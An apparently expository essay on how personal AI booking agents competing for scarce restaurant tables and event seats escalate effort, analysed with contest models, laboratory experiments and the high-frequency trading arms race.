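# Escalation among personal AI agents competing for the same scarce slots

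## What happens when everyone's agent wants the same table

A personal agent is an AI system that acts online for one user. It can read web pages, fill in forms and, with the user's permission, pay. Meta and OpenAI each launched one in September 2026. Such agents are well suited to booking things in short supply, such as a Saturday table at a fashionable restaurant or seats for a Broadway show. A slot is one unit of such a good, and a booking platform is the site or service that hands out slots. More agents do not create more slots, so if every agent checks more often or reacts faster because the others do, the extra effort largely cancels out and users as a group get no more slots than they would have anyway. Escalation is this rise in effort, in which each agent tries harder because the others do.

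In August 2026 the American booking platform Resy shut out a customer because his agent was looking for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib, in New York's West Village, "hundreds of times every hour of the day", as Jackson wrote in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* (2026), citing CNN. A Taiwanese article, 曾's *AI開始替消費者搶餐廳訂位* (2026), names the customer as JC Bahr-de Stefano, an investor at the venture capital firm Better Tomorrow Ventures, and puts the rate at about 200 requests an hour at one point. Jackson calls the penalty a ban, while 曾 calls it a temporary suspension. The Taiwanese article also advertises a booking product, so its details deserve some caution.

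The agent was making 200 attempts an hour, or one every 18 seconds, where an attempt is a request, page check, call or message meant to get a slot. If it kept that up around the clock, it would make 4,800 attempts a day for one dinner. A determined person could perhaps match that pace for a few minutes, but hardly through the night. The episode is good evidence of what one agent can do, but weaker evidence of a race, because it doesn't show how many other agents were watching the same page.

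### What an agent does at a booking site

*Restaurant Reservations*, the documentation for one such agent, covers four booking platforms. At Resy, Tock and SevenRooms, the agent can search for free tables, book, cancel, list the user's upcoming reservations and "snipe", which means booking automatically when a slot opens. It books through an API, which lets one program send instructions to another without anyone clicking on a page. OpenTable offers outsiders no booking API, so the agent prepares a pre-filled link and the user confirms the booking in a browser. Some platforms also have official connections to chatbots. Resy takes bookings inside OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Resy* page offers a similar connection for Claude.

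Slots reach the public in two ways. A restaurant may release a batch at an announced time, such as a month of tables at noon, which favours whoever books fastest. Or somebody cancels and a single table becomes available unpredictably, which favours whoever checks constantly. People used to sign up for cancellation alerts, but they still had to notice the alert and make the booking themselves, which an agent can do without the delay. *(When) Would you trust AI to book those Oasis concert ticket* (Gerring, 2025) describes the same arrangement at a leisure centre, where people on the waiting list for a full cycling class get only an e-mail when a place comes free.

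Most of these platforms give the slot to whoever asks first, mainly for practical reasons. The platform can confirm a booking in seconds without knowing anything about who else might want it, and it can explain any refusal by saying the table has gone. The rule was also roughly fair while humans did the asking, since no one could click much faster than anyone else or sit at a screen all night. A nurse on shift at noon couldn't compete with someone at a desk, but the differences between people were small compared with the difference between a person and a program.

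The arrangement is common well beyond restaurants. The startup Instinct and Meta have both promised that their agents, Instinct and Muse, will make it easier to get Broadway tickets and seats at sporting events, according to Palazzolo in *Entertainment-Booking Startup Ande Raises $52 Million From Lightspeed, Redpoint*. Driving tests, visa interviews and specialist clinics work the same way wherever an office opens a fixed number of appointments and fills them in order of request, and someone who doesn't get one may miss out on a job or a treatment. In October 2025, Gerring tried to have software book the cycling classes but failed because the leisure centre's system blocked bots, the agent would not store a password, and the method needed a home computer that stayed on. The last obstacle, at least, looks dated, since Muse works inside a virtual machine that Meta built and the user's computer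 can presumably stay off.

### One hundred people and ten tables

Suppose that 100 people want one of 10 identical tables, and that a table is worth $50 to whoever gets it, beyond the price of the meal. Although restaurants give reservations away free, people have traded them for money for years. *New York Banned Reservation Resales* (Columbia News Service, 2025) describes Appointment Trader, a site founded in 2021 that let users bid for other people's bookings at places like 4 Charles Prime Rib.

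At first nobody has an agent. All 100 people click when the ten tables are released, and luck decides who gets one, so each person has a 10% chance. A 10% chance of a table worth $50 is worth $5, and the 100 chances together are worth $500, the total value of the tables.

Now suppose everyone has an equally good agent. Ten of the 100 owners get a table, so each still has a 10% chance, but each now pays for an agent. Assume this costs $1 per owner, including a share of the subscription and the computing. (The cost is certainly above zero, since Jackson remarks that watching as intensive as the 4 Charles agent's will probably need a premium subscription.) Each person is left with $4 on average and the group with $400. The $100 spent on agents has bought no additional dinners, and the total may be much larger where owners can choose how hard their agents try.

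A diner still has a reason to get an agent, because each diner compares their own gain with and without one. The table below gives a single diner's average gain, depending on what that diner does and what the other 99 do. It assumes that an agent always clicks before a human does.

| | The other 99 have no agents | The other 99 have agents |
|---|---|---|
| **This diner has no agent** | $5 | $0 |
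| **This diner runs an agent** | $49 | $4 |

If no one else has an agent, running one raises a diner's chance of a table from 10% to certainty, which is worth $49 after the $1 cost, compared with $5 without an agent. If everyone else has one, a diner without an agent never gets a table, while running one is worth $4. An agent is also the better choice for every number in between. With 20 agents already competing, for instance, a twenty-first gives its owner a 10 in 21 chance, worth about $23 after the cost, while diners without agents get nothing. So each of the hundred diners adopts an agent whatever the rest do, and they all end up with the $4 in the bottom right corner, a dollar less than the $5 in the top left.

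In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant could do better by changing only their own. All hundred people using agents is a Nash equilibrium here, because anyone who stops alone goes from $4 to $0. Nobody using an agent is not an equilibrium, because the first person to start goes from $5 to $49. The situation is also a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each participant has one choice that is better for them whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if they all make it than if none do. Here, everyone gets $4 instead of $5. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if they both confess than if they both stay silent.

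The dilemma remains, though with smaller stakes, even if agents sometimes lose to humans. Suppose an agent only doubles its owner's weight, as if the platform drew a name for each table and gave two tickets to each person with an agent and one to each person without. A lone adopter then has about a 19% chance of getting a table, worth $8.46 after the $1 cost of the agent, compared with $5 without it. If the other 99 people all have agents, the one person without an agent has about a 5% chance, worth $2.57, compared with $4 if they also used one.

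This does depend on agents being cheap. In the version where agents always win, everyone runs one only if it costs less than $5, because that is all a 10% chance is worth. At $10, about 50 people would run agents, each for a one-in-five chance worth exactly $10, and the other 50 would give up on the restaurant. At $1 or a few cents, everyone would run one.

The dilemma arises because a diner who adopts an agent has no reason to count the loss to other diners. This loss is an externality, a cost or benefit of someone's action that falls on other people. In the example, the first adopter's average gain rises from $5 to $49, an improvement of $44. The other 99 people now share nine tables, worth $450, where they had shared an average of 9.9 tables, worth $495. Together they lose $45, or about 45 cents each, which they may never notice. Of that $45, $44 goes to the adopter and $1 is wasted.

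Some of the burden also falls on booking platforms, which have to answer the agents' requests, and on restaurants, which have to deal with the resulting bookings. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the New York restaurant Golden Steer, says AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled or contain an error, such as a table for five reserved for a party of two. Barmann (2026) relays her remark from the magazine Grub Street in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British restaurateurs have also had difficulty handling automated reservation requests since Muse arrived in the country. Both are complaints from people in the trade, and neither includes a count of how often the problems occur.

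The example leaves out the time agents save people, who used to refresh the page themselves. If each of the 100 diners spent ten minutes doing this and would gladly have paid $3 to avoid it, a $1 agent leaves everyone better off, even with the odds unchanged. Whether personal agents waste effort on balance therefore depends on how much tedious work they replace and how many more attempts they make once nobody has to sit through them. Agents may also draw in people who would never have bothered to try. If 200 people compete for the ten tables, each person's chance falls from 10% to 5%.

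### How many agents are in the race

The best figures are for Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that helps people meet their goals "proactively", meaning without waiting for each instruction. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, drawing on internal data, reports that some weeks later more than 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million were using it in some way. On 21 October, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent and that about a quarter of them used it on any given day, which works out to some 2.5 million daily users.

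None of these numbers covers Dots, OpenAI's agent, or Instinct. Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026) reports that Instinct had a following among venture capitalists and startup employees by late summer but admits users by invitation only. The numbers also don't measure how many people use an agent to hunt for scarce slots. The most common use of Muse is shopping, which more than a quarter of its users do, followed by connecting to services like e-mail and calendars.

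Companies that take these bookings see very little of this. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) collects what their executives told financial analysts in the autumn. In the week of Halloween, Uber completed about 320 million rides and food deliveries. Outside agents booked four of the rides and 500 of the deliveries. The delivery company DoorDash put its total at "maybe several hundred orders" since agents first connected to it. Airbnb takes nearly half a million bookings a day, and its chief executive called the number that come through Muse and Instinct "very non-material".

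These figures count only successes, so they are a poor guide to competition for scarce slots, even if they suggest that agents aren't swarming every venue. 爱范儿's *AI 打车，拿到“大结果”了吗？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, points out that Uber's four rides began in another company's assistant before Uber carried them out, and that Uber did not publish how many requests failed or stalled. Some certainly fail, since a number of large sites now turn agents away, according to a report by The Verge reproduced in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Failed attempts are especially important to count when a table is contested, because the 4 Charles agent could have made thousands of them in a day without adding a booking to anyone's statistics.

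Rides also differ from restaurant tables. The median customer needs 50 seconds to order an Uber, and a car is usually available, so an agent has no reason to watch all night for one. Matt Maher, founder of the technology firm M7 Innovations, draws a more sceptical lesson. He told Osmonbekov that anyone who wants to grab something immediately will find it easier to do it in person. That seems right for an ordinary booking on a quiet evening, but it is hard to believe for a table that becomes available again at three in the morning. A race for scarce slots also doesn't need many agents. If ten agents always beat people booking by hand, they would take all ten tables in the example and leave the other 90 people with nothing.

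Agents appear to have competed for tables in San Francisco. At noon on Monday, 9 November 2026, OpenTable released a month of reservations at Julius' Castle, a restaurant that had long been closed. Barmann tried to book one but got an error for each slot he selected, and within about 90 seconds the whole month was gone. Customers had complained of something similar the week before, when the New York pizza maker Anthony Mangieri announced a single night at the restaurant A16. One of them had a table for two in the checkout but lost it when all the reservations went within two seconds.

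Barmann found it hard to believe that humans had done all this by clicking and typing. He offers no further evidence, and humans could have done it. A restaurant with 20 tables, each filled twice a night, has 1,200 bookings over 30 nights. If a few thousand people were waiting at noon for a well-known place to reopen, they would fill the calendar in about the time it takes to complete a form. Both sell-outs also took place on OpenTable, where the agent in *Restaurant Reservations* cannot snipe and has to hand the last step to its owner. An agent that operates a web browser the way a person does could get around that, though nobody has shown that any did.

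Resellers' bots, which are older than personal agents, could also have booked all the tables at Julius' Castle. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that Double Chicken Please, a bar on New York's Lower East Side, began to receive bookings from bots soon after a ranking named it the best bar in North America. Its manager had learned to recognise them by their accounts, which often had invalid e-mail addresses made of jumbled letters and numbers, or a history of prime-time reservations every Friday and Saturday for weeks. A personal agent should leave different traces, since it normally books one table under the name of the person who plans to eat there. OpenTable could probably tell from its records whether the bookings at Julius' Castle came from personal agents, resellers' bots or many people booking quickly by hand.

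## How much effort the agents spend: models of contests

In the example of the 100 diners, an agent cost $1 and its owner could not make it try any harder. The owner of a real agent can tell it to check a page every hour or every 18 seconds, for one evening or for a month, and somebody has to pay for the computing each check uses. How much the diners waste therefore depends on how much effort they tell their agents to make.

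Economists call such a situation a contest. Players spend effort to raise their chance of winning, and they don't get that effort back even if they win. Economists have applied the idea to lobbying, lawsuits and wars. Dissipation is the share of the prizes' total value that the players use up trying to win them. With the $1 agents, the diners spent $100 competing for tables worth $500, so dissipation was 20%.

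### A raffle for one table

The standard model is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. It works like a raffle in which every attempt is a ticket and the platform draws one. If a player makes x attempts and all the others together make y, the player wins with probability x/(x + y). If the slot is worth V and each attempt costs c, the player's average gain is V·x/(x + y) − cx.

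Competition for cancelled bookings is close to a raffle. Suppose two agents check a restaurant's page at random moments, one of them twice as often as the other. When a table comes free, the next agent to check can book it. The more frequent checker will get there first two times out of three, just as if it held two of three raffle tickets. With evenly spaced checks, it would get there first three times out of four, so the raffle model may slightly understate how much frequent checking helps.

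An additional attempt raises the chance of winning by about y/(x + y)². This shrinks as x grows, because a player with many tickets is increasingly competing against their own. A player should go on adding attempts until the next one brings in no more than it costs, which happens when V·y/(x + y)² = c. If there are n identical players, they all make the same number of attempts, so y is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Putting these into the equation gives the number of attempts each player makes:

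x = V(n − 1)/(n²c)

Each player spends cx, or V(n − 1)/n², and the group spends V(n − 1)/n. As more players compete, each tries less hard, but the group wastes more in total. Two diners competing for one $50 table spend $12.50 each, which together is half the table's value. Ten diners spend $4.50 each and $45 in all, and a hundred spend about 50 cents each and $49.50 in all.

The two diners would do better to spend $1 each, since each would still win half the time and net $24 on average instead of $12.50. But if one stays at $1, the other can spend $6, win six times in seven and net about $37 on average. The best reply to $6 is about $11, and the best reply to $11 is close to $12.50. The escalation stops there because $12.50 is the best reply to itself. A diner who spent $20 against $12.50 would win more often, about 62% of the time, but would net less than $11 on average.

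### Ten tables

With several slots, the model needs a rule for how one set of attempts counts towards all of them. *A multi-winner nested rent-seeking contest* (Clark and Riis, 1996) has the platform draw a winner for each slot in turn. A player's attempts count in every draw until that player wins, and are then removed because each player can win only one slot. This resembles a run of cancellations in which agents stop looking once they have booked, although players in the model make all their attempts before the first draw, while a real agent that succeeds early can skip the rest.

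Suppose 100 identical diners compete for ten tables, and one of them makes 1% more attempts. Each diner starts with a 1 in 100 chance of winning any particular draw. The extra attempts raise that diner's chance of winning the first draw by 0.99%, slightly less than 1% because the diner's own tickets also enlarge the pool. The chance of winning the second draw rises by only 0.98%, because the diner is now also a little more likely to have won already and left. The effect weakens in the same way with each draw, down to about 0.90% in the tenth. In equilibrium, the value of all these improvements equals the cost of the extra attempts, so spending per player is

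cx = (V/n) × the sum, for j from 0 to k − 1, of [1 − 1/n − 1/(n − 1) − … − 1/(n − j)]

where k is the number of slots. The ten brackets add up to 9.43 in the example. Multiplying by $50/100 gives about $4.72 per diner, or $472 for the group. Dissipation is therefore 94%. The diners as a group keep only $28 of the $500, an average of 28 cents each, whereas with the fixed $1 agents they kept $4 each. If 200 people compete for the same ten tables, total spending rises to $486, and Clark and Riis show that it approaches the full value of the slots as the number of players grows.

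An earlier model, which the economist S. K. Berry published in 1993, implied much less waste. With these numbers, it would put total spending at $45. Clark and Riis traced the difference to Berry's formula for the chance of winning. In effect, attempts count only towards the first table, and the other nine go at random to people who have not yet won. Both calculations are correct for the rule they describe, so the amount of waste depends heavily on how many of the slots effort can influence.

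### Why cheaper attempts don't save anyone money

The cost of an attempt, c, appears in the formula for the number of attempts but not in the formula for spending, so when attempts become cheaper, players make more of them and spend the same amount of money. The table below shows this for 100 diners competing for ten restaurant reservations.

| Cost per attempt | Attempts per diner | Attempts in all | Total spending |
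|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | about 9 | about 940 | $472 |
| $0.01 | about 470 | about 47,000 | $472 |
| $0.001 | about 4,700 | about 470,000 | $472 |

An attempt to book a table costs about 50 cents for a diner who values their time at $30 an hour and needs a minute to load the page and look through the dates. An agent that does it for a cent could in principle save each diner 98% of that cost. But every other diner has the same agent, and diners keep adding attempts until the last one is worth only a cent. Each attempt then competes with fifty times as many others and is worth a fiftieth as much. The same arithmetic applies to spam, where a message costs almost nothing to send.

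This weakens the best argument for agents in the $1 example, that they spare people the tedium of refreshing a page. In a Tullock contest, owners use that saving to make more attempts, so an equal cost in fees and computing replaces the tedium.

The platform is worse off because it answers 47,000 requests instead of 940. If each request costs it a tenth of a cent, its bill rises from 94 cents to $47. The diners' spending and the platform's bill then total $519, more than the tables are worth. This can happen because the platform's bill is an externality, which the diners ignore.

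The last row of the table is plausible. At its reported rate, the agent seeking a reservation at 4 Charles Prime Rib would have made 4,800 attempts in a day, which is about what the model gives when each attempt costs a tenth of a cent. The match is a coincidence, since outsiders don't know what the reservation was worth to the agent's owner or how many rivals there were, but making that many attempts could be a sensible response when each one is so cheap.

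If an additional attempt costs the owner nothing, as under a subscription with unlimited use, the formula gives an infinite best number of attempts. The limit then has to come from elsewhere, such as a cap in the subscription, a block by the platform or the speed of the software. The provider still pays for the computing, and might decide for all its users how hard their agents try.

Spending falls if attempts become less effective. Suppose doubling a player's attempts multiplies their weight in the raffle by only 1.41, the square root of two, perhaps because the platform ignores some of the repeated checks. Total spending then halves to $236, but it still doesn't depend on the price of an attempt.

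### When the highest effort always wins

A player with few tickets can win a raffle by luck, but luck plays no part in an all-pay auction. The players who make the most effort get the slots, and no one gets their effort back, whether they win or lose. This is the extreme case of the Tullock contest, where the effect of effort is so strong that even a tiny lead is decisive.

With two diners and one $50 table, no pair of fixed amounts is stable. If both spend $20, either can win for certain by adding a cent. If one spends $30 and the other nothing, the first has wasted almost all of the $30. In equilibrium, each picks an amount at random between $0 and $50. A diner who spends $30 then wins 60% of the time, and a 60% chance at a $50 table is worth $30. Every other amount in that range also breaks even, so neither diner has a reason to prefer one. Each spends $25 on average, so together they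 use up the whole value of the table, whereas two diners in a raffle would use up half.

A similar argument applies to 100 diners and ten tables. Every amount a diner might choose to spend must bring the same average gain, or the diner would stop choosing the worse ones. Whoever spends the least never gets a table and so cannot gain anything. The average gain is therefore zero for every amount, and because the diners receive tables worth $500, they must spend $500 on average.

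That is only $28 more than in the raffle, but the spending is distributed very differently. In the raffle, every diner spends $4.72. In the all-pay auction, about four in five spend less than 15 cents, while about one in twenty spends more than $48. A platform could look for this difference in its records. It should see many moderately busy agents if the contest works like a raffle, or a few extremely busy agents and many that barely try if it works like an all-pay auction.

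The right model for a booking site depends on how much luck affects who gets the slot. When a restaurant releases a month of tables at noon and serves requests in order of arrival, a lead of a few milliseconds can be enough to win a table, so paying for speed resembles bidding in an all-pay auction. Hunting for cancellations is closer to a raffle, because even the agent that checks most often may check a second too early. Many cases fall in between. Even a noon release becomes partly a raffle if network delays vary unpredictably by more than the agents differ in speed. In laboratory contests, people generally do spend less when luck plays a larger part, according to the review *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018).

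### Better agents and better instructions

Differences in agent quality change both who wins and how much the contest wastes. Suppose two diners compete in a raffle for one $50 table, and one diner's attempts cost half as much as the other's. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) includes the equilibrium condition for this case, under which each diner spends the table's value times their chance of winning times their chance of losing. One diner's chance of winning is the other's chance of losing, so both spend the same amount. The diner with the cheaper attempts therefore makes twice as many and wins two times in three.

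Each diner spends $11.11. The favoured diner nets $22.22 on average and the other $5.56, while two equal diners would net $12.50 each. In an all-pay auction with the same cost advantage, the favoured diner would win three times in four and the other would net nothing on average. In both cases, the two diners waste less in total than two equal diners would. If one diner books by hand at 50 cents an attempt and the other has an agent that needs only a cent, the agent's owner wins the raffle 98% of the time, and each spends only 96 cents because the person without an agent hardly tries.

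With more players, the weaker ones may do best not to try. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the exact rule for who drops out when there is one prize. If ten equally good agents are already competing, anyone whose attempts cost over 11% more than theirs should make none. The ten-table example gives a similar result. A hundred agents make about 47,000 one-cent attempts between them, so a first attempt by somebody booking by hand is worth 1.1 cents but costs 50 cents. That person now has some chance of getting a table, unlike when agents always clicked first, but the chance is too small to justify a minute of their time.

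How well an agent performs also depends on its owner. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that bargained over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair of agents was dividing $4,000. All participants earned a larger bonus for a larger share and could test their instructions as often as they liked before submitting them. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained directly with each other. The wording of the instructions, converted into numbers that capture its meaning, explained 63% of the variation, and the writers' personal characteristics explained about 17%. Better AI models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent well "machine fluency".

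Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found nearly the opposite in a real market, where AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. In two of the four runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each employee's agent to either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals on average, and the same item sold for $3.64 more when Opus was the seller. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or at what price. Employees with Haiku did not seem to notice their disadvantage and rated their deals as fair as employees with Opus did.

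Imas and colleagues had people write a whole strategy and refine it by simulation, whereas the Anthropic employees were interviewed for less than ten minutes, and the company produced each agent's instructions from the interview. That probably left less room for the employees' skill to affect the results. Both studies concern bargaining, where one side's gain is the other's loss and little is wasted. For scarce slots, they suggest only that equal access to agents would not make the contest equal. An owner who tells an agent which half-hours are acceptable, when tables are released and how long to keep looking may get more from each attempt. Getting twice as much from each attempt has the same effect on the odds as halving the price of each attempt.

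### What people spend in laboratory contests

In decades of laboratory contests like these, with money as the prize, people have usually spent more than the equilibrium amount. Sheremeta reports that average effort in a sample of 30 raffle-type experiments was 72% above the prediction, and that in some experiments participants lost money on average. If the 100 diners overspent by as much, they would spend $811 to win tables worth $500. This extrapolation is rough at best, because it applies an average from many different experiments to one large crowd.

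Sheremeta lists several explanations. Some people enjoy winning itself and will pay to win a contest that has no prize. These people also spend more when there is a prize. Others make mistakes, or care more about beating their rivals than about how much money they make. Impulsiveness may matter most. Sheremeta measured it with a short test of whether people stop to check an answer that comes to mind easily.

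The theory is better at predicting what makes spending rise or fall than at predicting exact amounts. Total effort increases with the value of the prize and generally with the number of contestants, even when each spends less. Weaker players cut back when they face a stronger one. The prediction that total spending will be higher when a restaurant is more coveted or more agents compete for it is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of $472.

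People also overspend when they can see how much a rival has bid. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) had 1,395 people compete for 100 points in a live all-pay auction, where both players pay their bids, over 30 rounds against the same opponent. Suppose one player has bid 95 and the other 100. Giving up costs the first player 95 points, whereas bidding 105 and winning costs only 5 after counting the prize, so continuing makes sense. The opponent then faces the same choice. In 14% of pairs, the winning bid averaged more than the prize was worth, although in the typical pair it averaged about half the prize's value.

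Participants faced either another person or an AI agent, and what they were told about the opponent varied. Mentioning that the opponent was or might be human raised the typical price by 6.7 points, regardless of who the opponent was. Mentioning an AI trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8 points, while the plain description "an AI" had no detectable effect. Diners who know they are competing against well-tuned agents might therefore tell their own agents to try less hard, though the experiment did not test instructions to agents.

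A booking agent usually cannot see its rivals' attempts, so it should be less exposed to this kind of bidding war, but its search for cancellations can still go on too long. After 500 failed checks, the next check has the same chance of success as the first, so continuing looks just as sensible as starting did. An unlucky owner may therefore end up paying more than the table was worth.

### Where AI agents may depart from the theory

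Little is known about how AI agents compare with people in contests. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, searched for studies that compared language models with people in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions and found none. In several other games, language models played closer to the Nash equilibrium than people did, which would suggest that they overspend less in contests. But they were also more cooperative than people in some games and worse at coordination, so the pattern may not carry over to contests. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that people outperformed language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a related contest in which two players divide their forces among several battlefields.

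*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) is the nearest test. Its agents, which ran on Google's Gemini Pro, bid for shares of a resource. Each agent's share of the resource equalled its share of the total bids, so on average the payoff was the same as in a Tullock raffle. When the prompt told each agent to maximise its profit in the current round, bids converged on the Nash equilibrium. With two agents and a resource worth 2, the equilibrium bid is 0.5 each, which matches V(n − 1)/n².

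Bids fell far below that when the prompt covered ten rounds and stated that everyone would gain if all of them bid less. In one run, the two agents were bidding 0.1 and 0.2 by the third round. But this worked only when agents could see each other's bids. When there were more agents and they could see only the total, they behaved erratically, even though an agent needs only the total to work out its best bid. A booking agent normally has even less information, since it is told whether it got the table but not how many others tried. The prompts in these experiments also gave the payoff formula, which diners are unlikely to write out.

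The theory also assumes that players adjust, so if 50 rivals give up, the remaining ones should change how often they check. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had language models play ten rounds of a game in which each player can put money into a shared pot. People start by giving about half of what they have and then give less as they see what others do, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The models were small, older ones from the Qwen 2.5 family, so current agents may well adapt better. An agent that does not adapt would keep checking at the rate its owner first chose, even if the competition changed.

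Nobody can be sure what an agent is trying to maximise. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that developers cannot fully specify an AI system's goals, just as no contract covers every eventuality. In the contest model, a player weighs the value of the slot against the cost of getting it. An agent whose training rewarded completed bookings and ignored their cost would behave like the laboratory participants who pay just to win. The owner's instructions could have the same effect, since "get me a table at 4 Charles, whatever it takes" doesn't mention that the table is worth $50 to the owner.

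Owners may even give such instructions deliberately. Hadfield and Koh describe a two-stage bargaining game in which people first choose what their agents will want, and the agents then compete with those goals. An owner can in principle make an AI agent as stubborn as they like, whereas a human representative has their own preferences. Hadfield and Koh warn that if everyone makes their agent stubborn, the result could be a "race to the bottom" that destroys the gains the agents are bargaining over. In a contest for tables, owners who exaggerate how much they want one would push spending up in the same way. If every agent in the ten-table raffle acted as though a $50 table were worth $100, the diners would spend $943 on tables worth $500 in total.

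## Races in speed: what high-frequency trading shows

Stock exchanges, like most booking platforms, serve requests in order of arrival, and since the 2000s computers have sent most of them. High-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, is the best-documented case of automated agents racing each other for the same thing. Economists have explained why the race starts and estimated what it costs people who aren't in it.

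### How a stale price starts a race

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, trace the problem to how exchanges process requests. Their model begins with trading firms that post standing offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. These firms earn their money from the gap between the two prices, called the spread.

A share in a fund that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, might be worth $100. A trading firm offers to buy 1,000 shares at $99.95 and to sell 1,000 at $100.05. Ordinary investors accept these offers when they need to trade, and the firm earns 5 cents a share. Then the index jumps on another market, and everyone watching can see that a share in the fund is now worth $100.25. The firm's offer to sell at $100.05 is now stale, and anyone who buys all 1,000 shares before the firm withdraws the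 offer makes 20 cents on each, or $200.

The firm sends a request to cancel its offer. Other firms, which saw the same news at the same moment, send requests to buy. The exchange handles the requests one at a time, so only the first to arrive succeeds. If ten equally fast firms are racing, including the one that posted the offer, each comes first one time in ten. The firm that posted the offer therefore loses $200 nine times out of ten, or $180 on average, and each of the other nine gains $20 on average. Traders call this sniping, and developers of booking agents use the same word for grabbing a table.

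The firm that posts offers could become a sniper instead, so posting must also earn it $20 per jump. Since it loses an average of $180 per jump, it needs to make $200 from ordinary investors between jumps. At 5 cents a share, investors would have to trade 4,000 shares. If they trade fewer, the firm must widen its spread. Either way, investors who take no part in the race pay the whole $200 prize.

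This calculation doesn't depend on how fast the ten firms are. If they all cut their reaction time from five milliseconds to five microseconds (millionths of a second), the race ends a thousand times sooner, but the fund has still risen by 25 cents, the offer is still for 1,000 shares, and each firm still comes first one time in ten. A firm that kept its old equipment would never win a race or cancel a stale offer before another firm took it. So each firm upgrades, for the same reason that each of the hundred diners got an agent. In the model, new firms keep joining the race until total spending on speed equals the prize, so dissipation is 100%, as in the all-pay auction.

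Speed does shrink the prize where it shortens the time when the owner of an offer cannot react. On some cryptocurrency markets, an automatic pool of money quotes a price that can stay fixed for about 12 seconds, until the next block of transactions. Adadurov, Airapetian and colleagues (2026) studied four such pools in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* and calculated that updating the price every second would remove 84.5% of the price movement a pool is exposed to on average. The ten trading firms can already cancel whenever they like, so making all of them faster has no such benefit.

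### Cables, microwaves and a constant prize

Budish and colleagues tested the idea on two products that follow the S&P 500, a futures contract that trades in Chicago and an exchange-traded fund that trades in the New York area. Their prices move together almost perfectly over a few minutes but often don't over a few milliseconds, because news takes time to travel between the two markets. While the prices are out of line, a trader can buy the cheaper product and sell the more expensive one.

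Romero (2015) explains in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond article, that the median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005, when the data began, and 7 milliseconds in 2011, when they ended. The profit from a typical gap stayed about the same, so competition was not reducing the prize. Firms were spending more and more to be first to it. Budish and colleagues valued this one trade at about $75 million a year.

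Trading firms have spent heavily on speed, and each purchase helps its buyer until the others catch up. A $300 million private cable, completed in 2010, ran in a nearly straight line between Chicago and the New York area and cut a message's round-trip time from about 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon made it obsolete, because radio signals travel faster through air than light does through glass fibre. Firms have since bought undersea cables and rented space beside exchanges' computers, and in 2021 there were reports of satellite links reserved for traders.

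### Counting the attempts that fail

One pair of products is little evidence about the whole market, and ordinary trading records don't help much because they leave out the firms that lose races. A firm that tries to snipe an offer and arrives too late doesn't change the exchange's public list of offers. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used the exchange's own messages instead. The British financial regulator, where two of them worked, used its legal powers to obtain every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest listed companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. The roughly 2.2 billion messages included the replies that told traders they were too late.

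They counted a race when at least two participants went after the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The requests also had to arrive so close together that the second could not be a reply to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a request and report the result, and the fastest traders needed another 29 microseconds to respond, so two requests less than about 180 microseconds apart must have been reactions to the same earlier news. The permitted gap was longer when the exchange was slower, up to 500 microseconds.

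Among the 100 largest companies, the average stock had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If requests had arrived at random, two relevant ones would have come within 200 microseconds of each other only about 1.4 times a day, so coincidence explains almost none of these races. In half of them, the winner beat the first loser by less than 46 microseconds, and the most common margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. About 4% of the time, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers put the winner's ahead. The average stock's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day and accounted for 22% of the day's trading by value.

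Three firms won about 55% of the races and also lost nearly two-thirds of them, as the model predicts for equally fast rivals who race each other repeatedly. The top six firms won 82%. Participants outside the top six had posted 58%, by value, of the offers that racers took. Many of these participants apparently didn't try to cancel their offers, since an average race included about three attempts to take an offer and only 0.4 attempts to cancel one. Traders trying to take an offer won about 90% of the races.

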